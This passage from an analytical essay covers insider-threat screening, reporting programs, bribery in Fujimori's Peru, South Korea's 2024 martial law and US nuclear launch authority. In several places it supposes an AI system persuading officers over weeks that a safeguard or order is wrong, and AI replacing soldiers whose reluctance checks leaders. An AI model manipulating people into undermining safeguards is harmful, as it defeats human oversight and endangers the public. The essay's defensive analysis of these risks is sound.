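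The 83 percent success rate has several possible explanations. Some people had recovered from a medical problem. Others had been subject to a rule that was later dropped, such as one about poor job performance after hypnosis. The Air Force was also short of qualified guards, which may have made reviewers more lenient. By 2017, the Air Force had not yet assessed how well the new arrangement worked.

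### The base-rate problem

Dangerous insiders are so rare that even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag innocent people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. Every employee takes a polygraph test, and the examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be to fail.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare the innocent |
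|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | about 1,600 | about 40 |
| Spies among those who fail | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

At the first threshold, the test wrongly flags about 16 percent of the 9,990 innocent people, or roughly 1,600, who far outnumber the eight spies it catches. The stricter threshold nearly eliminates false accusations but misses eight of the ten spies.

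Real screening is harder than this because examiners can't ask about a specific event. They have to ask general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and an honest employee may not be sure what counts. A pass can also create false confidence. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

The National Research Council treats the choice of threshold as a value judgment about the harm a spy could do and the harm of accusing or losing innocent people. Nuclear units can reduce the harm to innocent people by responding first with a short suspension and no accusation. A commander can then act on a weak suspicion and look into it. But no missile squadron could suspend 16 percent of its officers every time it ran a check. The rarer compromised insiders are, the more of those suspensions would fall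 on innocent officers.

### Would the program notice a persuaded officer?

Most of the program's criteria concern impairment, misconduct or disloyalty. Suppose an outsider convinces the lieutenant, over several weeks, that her superiors have lost control of the missiles and that only she can prevent a disaster, by interfering with them. She could still pass every drug test and credit check. Because she believes she is protecting her country, she could also honestly tell a polygraph examiner that she isn't disloyal.

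A few of the criteria come closer to covering a certified person whom an outsider is deceiving. Commanders should worry about concealment that leaves someone open to exploitation, so it would count against her if the outsider had talked her into keeping their conversations secret. Sharing classified information with the outsider would be a security violation. The manual also mentions associating with criminals, but only when the association is known or witting, and she may have no idea whom she is dealing with. Sound judgment is the most relevant quality on the list, but a commander has to infer it from her past behavior, and someone with excellent judgment can still reach a terrible conclusion from convincing false evidence.

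The requirement for a positive attitude toward nuclear duty might reveal an officer who had been persuaded that the weapons were immoral, but it would not reveal one who had come to believe a false warning of attack. It may also screen out some of the people most inclined to question a suspicious order, though there are no figures on this.

Defenders of the program can reply that it doesn't rely on a single test. Colleagues see the lieutenant every week, and someone adopting an alarming new belief may become secretive, lose sleep or start asking odd questions. The commander can suspend her for any of this without knowing the cause. She might also report the outsider herself, especially before she is convinced. These are advantages over a background check, which may be years old.

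Crewmates are most likely to notice that an outsider has changed a crew member's beliefs when the persuasion is slow and they are unaffected by it. A false emergency that lasts twenty minutes leaves no time to notice a change. If the outsider is also working on her crewmates, they may share her new belief and see nothing strange in it. The duty to self-report has a similar weakness, because it covers things she recognizes as a threat to her own reliability, and she thinks she is seeing clearly for the first time. A requirement to report any outsider who takes an interest in her nuclear duties would be more useful, because she knows that a stranger asked about her job even if she doesn't realize that the stranger misled her.

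## Noticing and reporting a compromised colleague

A missile officer who thinks a crewmate is behaving strangely can tell a commander who knows them both. In larger organizations, often no supervisor knows both people. The Energy Department has more than 13,000 federal employees and over 120,000 contractor staff, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). A supervisor, a network administrator and a personnel clerk might each notice part of what is wrong with the same worker and never share what they know. An *insider-threat program* tries to detect harmful insiders across an organization by monitoring, pooling records and taking reports from colleagues.

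### From signal to intervention

Suppose an engineer at a weapons laboratory begins copying files that have nothing to do with his project. Monitoring software records the copying. The personnel office knows that he has just lost a promotion, and a colleague reports that he keeps mentioning a new online friend who is fascinated by his work. None of this means much alone, so the program collects it all in one office, often called a hub. Analysts there look for an innocent explanation (his manager may have asked him to prepare for an audit) and decide how worried to be. The laboratory can then talk to him, help with whatever is troubling him, limit his access or refer him to investigators.

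*Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) made these programs compulsory for US government agencies after Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave a huge collection of classified files to WikiLeaks. A year later, in *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, Obama (2012) told agencies to gather, centrally analyze and respond to information about threats, monitor the use of classified networks, train the workforce, and protect privacy and civil liberties. One of the 26 standards requires training within 30 days of hiring or of gaining access to classified information, and every year after that.

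Most private companies have no such obligation, but CISA publishes voluntary advice for them. In January 2026 it issued guidance on forming a team from several disciplines to manage insider threats, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026). The larger guide that CISA updated in September recommends involving physical security, personnel, computing, legal and privacy staff, as Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports. For remote work, it advises employers to review how staff handle equipment, documents, home internet connections and extra digital storage, and to train them for working outside the office.

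Press accounts of the advice on AI differ. Security Today describes warnings about insiders who poison training data, alter a model's parameters or leak information through unapproved AI tools, and about outsiders who use AI-generated phishing messages or deepfakes. *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (Mascellino, 2026) and SecureWorld describe the AI material as covering only manipulation and deception. The remedies Security Today lists are training employees to use AI, securing existing tools, classifying sensitive data and reviewing the agreements that govern AI systems. These may help against a fake voice on the telephone, but they would do less for an employee who has discussed a question with an AI system for weeks and come to agree with it.

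### The Energy Department's program

The executive order was about classified information. When the Energy Department set up its program in 2014, it sensibly extended the coverage to people, facilities and nuclear material. More than eight years later, GAO found that the department still hadn't fully met seven of the 26 standards. Some employees with clearances weren't getting adequate training. The department wasn't monitoring all its classified networks and didn't know how many stand-alone ones it had.

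The department had also split the program between two offices. The senior official responsible for the program worked in the security office, while the counterintelligence office ran the hub and could withhold information to protect an investigation. The department's inspector general found that the senior official couldn't see the cases the hub was referring to others.

Counterintelligence staff had a reason for secrecy, since a suspect may be watching the investigators. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to check whether he was under suspicion. A hub therefore has to limit who can see its files, but it makes little sense to deny access to the person in charge of the program.

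Outside reviewers made about 50 findings and recommendations. NASA, which the department was paying for technical help, ended the arrangement early because so little had changed. Energy officials had told NASA's reviewers that the program didn't need more documentation because the staff already knew what they should be doing. The officials also said that documentation could lead to more accountability.

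In December 2024 the department issued a new order that put the hub under the senior official and spelled out the duties of contractors and local working groups. By May 2026, GAO considered five of its seven recommendations implemented. The other two, on tracking reviewers' recommendations and identifying the staff and money the program needs, were partly implemented. This is progress, but GAO closed several recommendations based on the order's wording, which doesn't show that the department now meets all 26 standards.

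### What the 97 percent figure means

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or coworkers before they attacked, and their organizations ignored the signs. The findings of the underlying research are less dramatic than this summary suggests.

The *Insider Threat Study*, by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security program at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 acts of sabotage against American organizations between 1996 and 2002. The insider's behavior had concerned somebody in 80 percent of the cases, and people at work had noticed it in 97 percent of those, or about 78 percent of the total. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) analyzed the 30 cases that had enough information for more detailed study, and in 97 percent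 of them the insider had drawn concern at work. Files are probably fuller when colleagues remember trouble, so this selection may have raised the figure. Moore and colleagues warn against generalizing from their cases.

The U.S. Secret Service and CERT found that 74 percent of the insiders whose behavior had caused concern faced consequences for it. Managers apparently dealt with the lateness or the quarrel without seeing it as a warning of sabotage. That is understandable, because tardiness, arguments and poor work are common among people who will never sabotage anything. Neither study had a comparison group of such people. Suppose that 5 percent of a workforce of 130,000, or 6,500 people, behave in these ways in a given year. If ten employees are planning sabotage and eight of them show the same signs, only about 1 in 800 of the people who cause concern is a saboteur.

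Some signs were much more specific. In 31 percent of the sabotage cases, someone else knew about the insider's plans, intentions or activities. A coworker knew in 64 percent of those, or roughly one in five of all the sabotage cases. The insider had made a direct threat in a fifth of all the cases, including some of the same ones, nearly always to someone other than the target. A program probably gains more by persuading these witnesses to come forward than by collecting more complaints about lateness.

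### Why people keep quiet

People systematically underreport signs of security problems, according to Bunn and Sagan, who cite a 2003 study by Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies of the Defense Personnel Security Research Center. Wood and Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and coworkers were willing to report something plainly connected with security, such as giving classified documents to an unauthorized person. They were much less willing to report a colleague's drinking or debts, because they couldn't see what these had to do with national security. Researchers at the center later developed an improved reporting system, which the Defense Department adopted.

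The incentives also discourage reporting. Someone who reports a friend may lose the friendship, damage a career and turn out to be wrong. If the report prevents a disaster, nobody may know. A witness can also hope that someone else will speak up, which is the same social shirking that Sagan feared among guards.

### Four cases

Edward Snowden's colleagues had little to notice. In 2013 Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, gave journalists a large number of classified documents about the agency's surveillance. He had worked as a systems administrator, so moving files looked like part of his job. A 2011 executive order had required agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats, but the Hawaii site hadn't yet installed the NSA's newest software for detecting leaks. The NSA later told Congress that a coworker had typed a password at Snowden's computer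 without realizing Snowden could capture it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, responded with a two-person rule for system administrators. This was reasonable, because copying a mass of files happens at a definite moment when a second person can refuse consent. But other controls there were slow to tighten. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA still wasn't consistently locking its server racks and hadn't much reduced the number of people with privileged access.

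Sharif Mobley's coworkers apparently never reported his remarks, although the rules required them to report suspicious behavior. Mobley worked as a laborer at American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. Bunn and Sagan count five plants, while the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* counts six. He had unescorted access to the plants, but not to their vital areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. They may have taken him for a joker, as colleagues did with the Marine at Bangor who talked about suicide. In 2010 Yemen arrested Mobley as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. There is no public evidence that he harmed any of the plants.

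Jack Teixeira's supervisors noticed his suspicious behavior and tried to handle it themselves. Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and he shared classified documents on the chat service Discord until his arrest in April 2023. In September 2022, a member of the unit saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. His superiors told him the next month to stop looking into matters outside his job, but someone saw him doing it again in January 2023. The Air Force's inspector general later found that a few people knew most of this and deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, some because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that the leak would probably have ended months earlier if any one of three of these people had spoken up.

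Several offices each had part of the information about Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people and wounded 29 at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. For years he had justified suicide bombing and defended Osama bin Laden in front of his peers and superiors. An FBI-led counterterrorism task force in San Diego had intercepted his emails to a man whom the press identified as the al-Qaeda preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

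San Diego wanted an investigation, but Hasan's case belonged to the task force's Washington office, which gave it lower priority. An official there read only his formal evaluations, which were all positive, and decided that the emails were research. Each office wrongly believed that the other was watching for further messages. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by Amy Zegart, attribute the misleading evaluations to their writers' incentives. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, some colleagues feared accusations of discrimination against a Muslim, and Hasan was about to transfer to another base anyway. The more candid local files didn't follow officers between posts. A hub might have connected the emails with what his colleagues had heard, but only if one of them had recorded it somewhere the hub had access to.

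### Punishment or support

Teixeira's colleagues feared an overreaction, and a program that treats every report as the start of a prosecution will make more people fear one. Punishment can also provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. In the Secret Service and CERT cases, a specific event or series of events triggered 92 percent of the attacks. The trigger was dismissal in 47 percent, a dispute with an employer in 20 percent and a demotion or transfer in 13 percent. These figures show that the danger is high after such events, but they don't prove that gentler managers would have had fewer attacks, because many of these employees had given their employers good reason to act.

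Support alone could give a saboteur more time. To reduce that risk, an employer can suspend the person's access without accusing them of anything, as a nuclear unit can, and offer help in the meantime. If dismissal is unavoidable, access should end at the same moment. In the sabotage cases, 59 percent of the insiders had already left the organization, and many got back in through accounts or connections that nobody had closed. CISA's updated guide also advises removing access, recovering equipment and escorting former employees on any later visit.

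### How widely to monitor

Broad monitoring records what everyone does on the organization's computers. It doesn't depend on a colleague's suspicion, which makes it useful against someone like Snowden, but it produces many alerts about people doing their jobs. Narrow monitoring focuses on people who have the most access or about whom someone has already raised a concern. In the sabotage cases, 90 percent of the insiders had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, which is a reason to watch administrators closely.

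Watching only people who are already under suspicion is riskier than watching everyone. Moore and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which managers who trust an employee monitor that person less, discover fewer problems and so trust the employee even more. A reasonable compromise is to record everyone's activity on sensitive systems but let analysts open an individual's records only for a stated reason.

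Neither approach detects much of a persuader's work. An outsider can talk to an officer for months on the officer's own phone, which the employer doesn't monitor and usually shouldn't. The officer may do nothing unusual at work until the harmful act. In that case, the organization depends on the officer, or someone close to the officer, to report the conversations.

### Named or anonymous reports

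Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, especially when the report concerns a superior. But analysts may be unable to ask a follow-up question, and people can make malicious reports without consequence. A persuader could exploit this by sending false accusations against the one officer who keeps refusing to cooperate. If the unit's commander can suspend people on weak suspicion, the accusation might remove that officer from the roster for months.

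Confidential reporting avoids most of these problems. The receiving office knows who made the report and can question them, but keeps their name from the reported colleague and, where possible, from the supervisor they share. An organization can still accept anonymous tips, provided it looks for independent evidence before suspending anyone based on a tip.

### Privacy and morale

The obvious objection to insider-threat programs is that they monitor thousands of innocent people to find a few guilty ones. Employees who know that a hub collects information about their troubles may avoid seeing a counselor, or hesitate to complain about waste or illegality for fear that analysts will class them as disgruntled. Members of religious or ethnic minorities can also be suspected unfairly. The officers around Hasan were right to think that discrimination was possible, though his support for suicide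 bombing was a matter of conduct rather than faith.

Defenders can answer that people who accept a clearance also accept some scrutiny, that monitoring covers the employer's systems and not private life, and that the federal standards require privacy protections and staff who know the law. Those answers depend on whether agencies follow the standards in practice. The Energy Department had failed to meet some of them, including the one requiring formal training in privacy and civil liberties for the people running its program. The chair of one site's insider-threat working group told GAO about briefings twice a year, while the chair of another site's group said the site offered no such training beyond what the department's insider-threat office had provided.

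Monitoring may also create the resentment it is meant to detect. Moore and colleagues list restrictions on online activity and violations of workplace privacy among the grievances of the saboteurs they studied. Mika Aalto, who runs the training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that fear-based monitoring and punitive compliance training have failed to change behavior. Aalto sells an alternative, so he has an interest in this claim, but it fits Bunn and Sagan's advice. They recommend complaint procedures that lead to visible results, praise for good work and action against bullying bosses, all of which cost little. None of this evidence measures how much monitoring harms morale or how much sabotage it prevents, so the case for the most intrusive monitoring is weakest where an insider could do only modest damage.

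### Making a persuader's approach reportable

The target of a persuasion attempt can report it before anyone else notices a change, and one report could protect other targets. But the target must first recognize the attempt. US rules already require people with security clearances to report attempts to get classified information from them and contact with known or suspected foreign intelligence services. These rules may not cover a friendly stranger or an AI system that never asks for a secret and only argues that a certain order would be wrong or that a certain safeguard does more harm than good.

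A rule requiring officers to report any outsider, human or AI, who takes an interest in their sensitive duties would catch more of these approaches. It could also cover outsiders who urge them to perform, delay or refuse an official act, or who ask them to keep the conversation from their superiors. Officers would have to report the contact whether or not they found the outsider's argument convincing. The rule would produce many reports of harmless curiosity, so making a report should take only a minute or two and usually lead to nothing more than a note.

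Targets must also expect no penalty for reporting. By the time they become uneasy, they may have said too much and may be embarrassed at having been taken in. An organization can promise that a prompt report will never count against someone's certification and that it will treat minor indiscretions leniently if the person discloses them. It can't credibly promise to overlook a serious leak, which is a reason to encourage people to report at the first contact, before they have done anything wrong.

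Officers also need someone outside their chain of command to report to. A persuader may tell them that their commander is part of the danger, and an officer who half believes this won't take the story to the commander. That officer might still tell a doctor, a chaplain or an inspector general, if they know the person will listen and can pass on the warning without naming the source.

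## Dividing authority among institutions

An officer who distrusts a commander can go to an inspector general, but the commander and the inspector general serve in the same armed force and ultimately answer to the same president. If the president is the compromised insider, resistance has to come from people the president did not choose and cannot easily dismiss. Constitutions separate powers partly to ensure such people exist.

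### How constitutional checks differ from a two-person rule

The people who run a government owe their positions to different groups, unlike the two officers in a launch center, who have the same employer and training and whom the Air Force expects to cooperate. In the United States, the voters of a district choose a representative for two years, the voters of a state choose a senator for six, and the Electoral College chooses a president for four. Federal judges, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, serve for life. Anyone trying to win over all of these officials would have to deal with people who depend on different supporters and leave office at different times.

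James Madison made the classic argument for this arrangement in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 that defended the proposed US constitution. He wanted each branch to have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the other branches and should not depend on them for their pay. He argued that officeholders also need the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who cares only about his own importance will still defend the Senate's powers, because his importance depends on them.

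A two-person rule relies on the second person being conscientious, whereas Madison's separation of powers is supposed to work even if officeholders are selfish. This helps against someone who recruits insiders, because the recruiter has to overcome a senator's self-interest as well as his sense of duty.

Madison accepted some exceptions. Judges need special qualifications, so it may be best to let the other branches pick them, and a judge with a permanent post will soon stop feeling dependent on whoever made the appointment. The legislature tends to dominate in a republic, so Madison would split it into two chambers elected in different ways. The American states and the national government can also keep each other in check. A large country contains so many interests and religious sects that a majority will rarely unite behind an unjust cause. All of these measures reduce dependence among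 the people whose agreement a would-be tyrant needs.

The essay gives no role to disciplined national parties. A senator whose re-election depends on the president's supporters may gain more by helping the president than by defending the Senate, in which case the senator's ambition works against the separation of powers.

### Veto players

Political scientists now often analyze such systems in terms of *veto players*. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before the status quo can change. A president, a legislative chamber or a party in a coalition government can be a veto player. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move further apart and as each group becomes more united internally.

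The distance between veto players' preferences can matter more than the number of players. Suppose three bodies must agree before a government can change a budget of 50. Their ideal budgets are 60, 62 and 70, and each prefers figures closer to its ideal. The first body will accept any increase up to 70, which is as far above its ideal as 50 is below it. The other two would go higher, so all three can agree on anything between 50 and 70. Adding a fourth body with an ideal of 65 makes no difference, because it would accept any of those figures too, but adding one with an ideal of 40 blocks every increase.

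Internal unity matters because a divided chamber has several possible majorities, so a proposer who can't win over one group of members may succeed with another. This is equally useful to an honest legislator seeking a compromise and to someone offering bribes.

The theory has two limits as a guide to security. It treats the veto players' positions as given, whereas a persuader tries to change them. If someone talks the fourth body into raising its ideal from 40 to 60, the obstacle will be gone even though the constitution is unchanged. The theory also describes changes that need other people's agreement, and is less informative about a leader who acts without it.

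Veto players can also block measures that a country needs. Tsebelis argues that his framework helps predict regime instability in presidential systems. One plausible reason is that a president who can neither pass laws nor dismiss the legislature may be tempted to go around it. Presidents facing hostile legislatures used soldiers to try to do this in Peru in 1992 and South Korea in 2024.

### What Peru's institutions cost

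President Alberto Fujimori of Peru succeeded in closing Congress and suspending the constitution in 1992. Elections resumed in 1995, and from then on his government kept the institutions in place but corrupted the people in them. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service, did most of the corrupting. He demanded signed receipts for his bribes and filmed many of the meetings, sometimes secretly.

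*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these receipts, contracts and videotapes to compare the bribes paid to different officials. Its figures cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | $5,000–$20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000–$10,000 | About $250,000 |
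| Owners of large television channels | $500,000–$1.5 million | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no payment data for 26 judges who reportedly took bribes. Even if the guess is far off, the total for television would still be much larger.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and another five to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues. Bribing 17 of the 69 opposition members was therefore enough. Buying two more defectors than necessary also kept the price down, since no single defector could threaten to end the majority.

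Judges were cheap to bribe for similar reasons. Montesinos needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges who decided a case to win it. In the lower courts, he could often steer a case to a judge he had already paid. Fujimori had also moved many judges to provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them, and by 1997 provisional judges made up 73 percent of the judiciary. They lacked the permanent tenure that Madison had relied on to make judges independent of the people who appointed them.

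Besides handing out money, Montesinos arranged promotions and favorable court rulings, and he blackmailed people with films from a brothel where his agents had hidden cameras. He also spoke warmly about friendship and teamwork. He paid in monthly installments to give recipients a reason to stay loyal, and the tapes made them afraid to leave. The tapes also protected him from President Fujimori, whom they could destroy.

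### Why television cost most

The simplest explanation is that television owners were richer than judges and wanted more. McMillan and Zoido think this is only part of the explanation, because many channels were deep in debt, which made their owners readier to accept.

They put more weight on bargaining power. Montesinos needed only some of the many corruptible legislators and judges, so Congress was a k-of-n approval system in which he could pick the cheapest k members. But he needed all n of the widely watched television channels, because one honest broadcaster could expose everything the others hid. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of what the channels' silence was worth to Montesinos.

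Television also mattered because it let citizens act together. A person who learns that the government has broken the rules gains little by protesting alone. She is more likely to protest if she knows that others know too, and that they know she knows. A broadcast gives millions of people this shared knowledge at once, which a private rumor can't do.

McMillan and Zoido also express the relationship in symbols. Let V(M, J) be the value to Montesinos of his position, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is the same for the judges. They call the two checks complementary if

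V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) + V(0, 1),

so that controlling both is worth more than the sum of controlling each alone. They argue that V(1, 0) is positive but that V(0, 1) is zero. In other words, bribed journalists were useful even without bribed judges, but bribed judges were useless while the press was free.

The zero is probably too strong. In 1997 Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, began broadcasting investigations of the intelligence service. He later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The government stripped the Israeli-born Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, and foreigners could not legally own a channel. A compliant judge, who cost a few thousand dollars, then gave control of Channel 2 to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos.

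The prices also don't directly measure how strong each check was. They depended on what the seller could demand as well as what Montesinos feared, and the accounts leave out anyone who would never sell. They include no price for the television channel that did him the most damage, because he never bought it.

### How the scheme collapsed

On September 14, 2000, Fernando Olivera, a member of Congress, played one of Montesinos's own tapes at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, to join the president's side. Nobody has established how the tape left Montesinos's office.

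Channel N, a cable station that only tens of thousands of people watched, showed the tape repeatedly. Montesinos threatened the owners of the larger channels, but they began to broadcast it too, perhaps because too many people already knew about it. Kouri said on air that the $15,000 was a personal loan. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela, and more than 1,400 Peruvians in his network faced criminal charges.

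Channel N belonged to *El Comercio*, a profitable newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. McMillan and Zoido suggest that the family may have valued its reputation too highly to sell, or that Montesinos may have thought the channel too small to bother with. In either case, the owners did not need his money. Madison wanted officeholders to be financially independent of one another for much the same reason.

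A corruption scheme that needs 1,400 people can be exposed by any of them. But Montesinos controlled much of the state for years before a leak mattered. That leak was damaging partly because the tape showed a payment. If the congressman had been persuaded to switch sides instead of paid, he would have left no evidence as incriminating.

### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:28 p.m. on December 3, 2024. The constitution allows this in wartime or a comparable emergency, but the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly, or 151 of 300, demand it. The assembly can't prevent a declaration. Its members have to act to end martial law, just as a missile crew has to act to stop another crew's launch, so Yoon's plan depended on keeping them from voting.

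Yoon needed several groups to cooperate:

- **The Cabinet** had to deliberate before the declaration. According to Kim Tong-hyung (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Yoon called 11 members to his office. Several of them later testified that he told them of his decision and did not invite discussion. Nine others received no call or heard too late.
- **The police** had to seal off the assembly. About 1,900 officers did so, according to I-CONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*.
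- **The army** had to enforce the decree. Its chief, Park An-su, became martial law commander at 11:25 p.m., and more than 200 soldiers arrived at the assembly around midnight.

The Cabinet didn't stop President Yoon from declaring martial law. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo testified that he tried to talk Yoon out of it. But the ministers owed their jobs to Yoon, and although they could advise him at their meeting, they had no effective way to block him. Madison's rule about appointments was meant to avoid this kind of weakness.

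Some of the people who received orders resisted more effectively. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the army's Capital Defense Command testified that a superior told him to bring lawmakers out of the building, and that he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, a senior intelligence official, testified that he did nothing when asked to help track down politicians for arrest. Yoon has disputed much of this testimony. Most of the soldiers did not mutiny, but they did not try very hard to carry out their orders. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, counts their hesitation among the reasons martial law failed, along with the protesters who rushed to the assembly and the lawmakers who climbed its walls to get in.

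At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including some from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and the Cabinet formally lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after it began.

Despite the unanimous vote, the resolution would have failed if the police had kept out another 40 of those members, because the rest could not have reached 151. The result also depended on the previous election, which had given opposition parties 192 seats, enough to pass the resolution without Yoon's party. Had his own party held most of the seats, the same constitutional clause might have given much less protection. In veto-player terms, the assembly mattered because its majority's preferences were so far from the president's.

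Party loyalty slowed Yoon's removal. Impeachment required 200 votes, so the opposition needed at least eight members of his party. The first motion failed because the ruling party boycotted the vote, and a second passed on December 14 with 204 votes, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. The Constitutional Court then held 11 hearings with 16 witnesses, according to USALI's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. In April 2025, all eight justices voted to remove Yoon.

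Delury (2025), in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, credits the separation of powers with the president's defeat. That is fair for the months after lawmakers voted to end martial law. On the night itself, though, they could vote only because armed soldiers let them. If the soldiers had cleared the chamber before 1 a.m., the lawmakers' legal power to end martial law would have had little effect. No constitution lists the reluctance of ordinary soldiers as a check on the president, and that check would disappear if AI systems did the soldiers' work.

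### What the courts have decided since

Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026) counts ten criminal cases against Yoon. In the most serious, a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The judge found that he had used soldiers and police in an illegal attempt to seize the assembly, arrest politicians and hold unchecked power for a "considerable" time, according to the Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). Former defense minister Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years. Yoon appealed, and the Seoul High Court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to journalist Yoon Min-sik's *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection* (2026).

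In July 2026 the Supreme Court made one of his prison sentences final, upholding seven years for violating the Cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation to hide the lapse, and using his security forces to resist arrest. The court treated skipping the Cabinet's discussion as a crime in itself, which gives future ministers a stronger reason to insist on a real meeting.

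On November 19 the Supreme Court voted nine to three to overturn Han's conviction for helping to impose martial law. A lower court had found that Han assembled ministers to make the decree appear legal. The justices held that prosecutors had not proved this intent and sent the case back, as KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports. They left in place a finding that Han had discussed cutting off water and electricity to media outlets critical of Yoon. A week later the court confirmed Yoon's acquittal on a charge of lying at Han's trial about when he had planned the Cabinet meeting, according to Yonhap's *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

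A separate case concerns drones that South Korea's military sent into North Korea before the declaration. On December 4, 2026, the Seoul High Court found that Yoon had approved the flights to provoke the North and create conditions for martial law. The court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23, partly because it interpreted the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly, according to Yonhap's *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

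If North Korea had retaliated, the ministers, soldiers and lawmakers would all have faced a real crisis. Many who resisted a baseless decree might have supported one that seemed justified by an attack. A single manufactured event could have given all three groups the same reason to agree.

### Sole authority over nuclear weapons

South Korea's assembly could undo martial law within hours, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so any check on a nuclear order has to work before then. In the United States, the president has sole authority to give that order.

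The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. Later presidents kept the decision for themselves, and the military built its procedures around that arrangement. A president would normally consult senior advisers but doesn't need their agreement. Officers at the Pentagon or another command center confirm the president's identity by code and send the order to the crews. The two-person rule applies only to the people below the president who carry out the order.

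Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, but that power may not prevent a president from starting a nuclear attack alone. Presidents of both parties have used military force without a declaration. Courts have generally avoided these disputes, and a lawsuit would take longer than a launch.

### Harold Hering's question

In 1973, Air Force Major Harold Hering was training to join a missile crew when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It held that a launch officer didn't need to know this, though Hering argued that as a human being he did.

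The Air Force had serious reasons for its position. If each crew first had to satisfy itself about the president's state of mind, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever be launched. Crews underground also have no good way to judge a president's state of mind. But Hering's question, which no one has since answered better for a missile officer, exposed a real gap. The Air Force certified the reliability of everyone who would carry out a launch order, but nobody certified the president, who would give it.

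### Improvised checks in 1974 and 2021

Senior officials have twice tried to provide the missing check themselves. In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about the president's drinking and emotional state. By his later account, he told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unusual order from the White House, including a nuclear one. No written instruction has been found, so it is uncertain what the commanders understood or would have done.

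In January 2021, two days after a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask what would stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that Milley then gathered the officers who handle such orders, went over the procedure and reminded them that he was part of it. Milley later told the Senate that he was not in the chain of command but was in the "chain of communication", and that he had not tried to insert himself into the president's decision.

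Whether these steps were prudent or improper depends partly on how dangerous one thinks each president was. As safeguards, both were weak. Either president could have dismissed or bypassed the official involved, and neither Schlesinger nor Milley had a legal right to veto a valid order. A general who secretly served a foreign power could use the same method to block a lawful response to an attack, and because the check is informal, outsiders would have no way to distinguish him from a loyal officer restraining a dangerous president.

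### The duty to refuse unlawful orders

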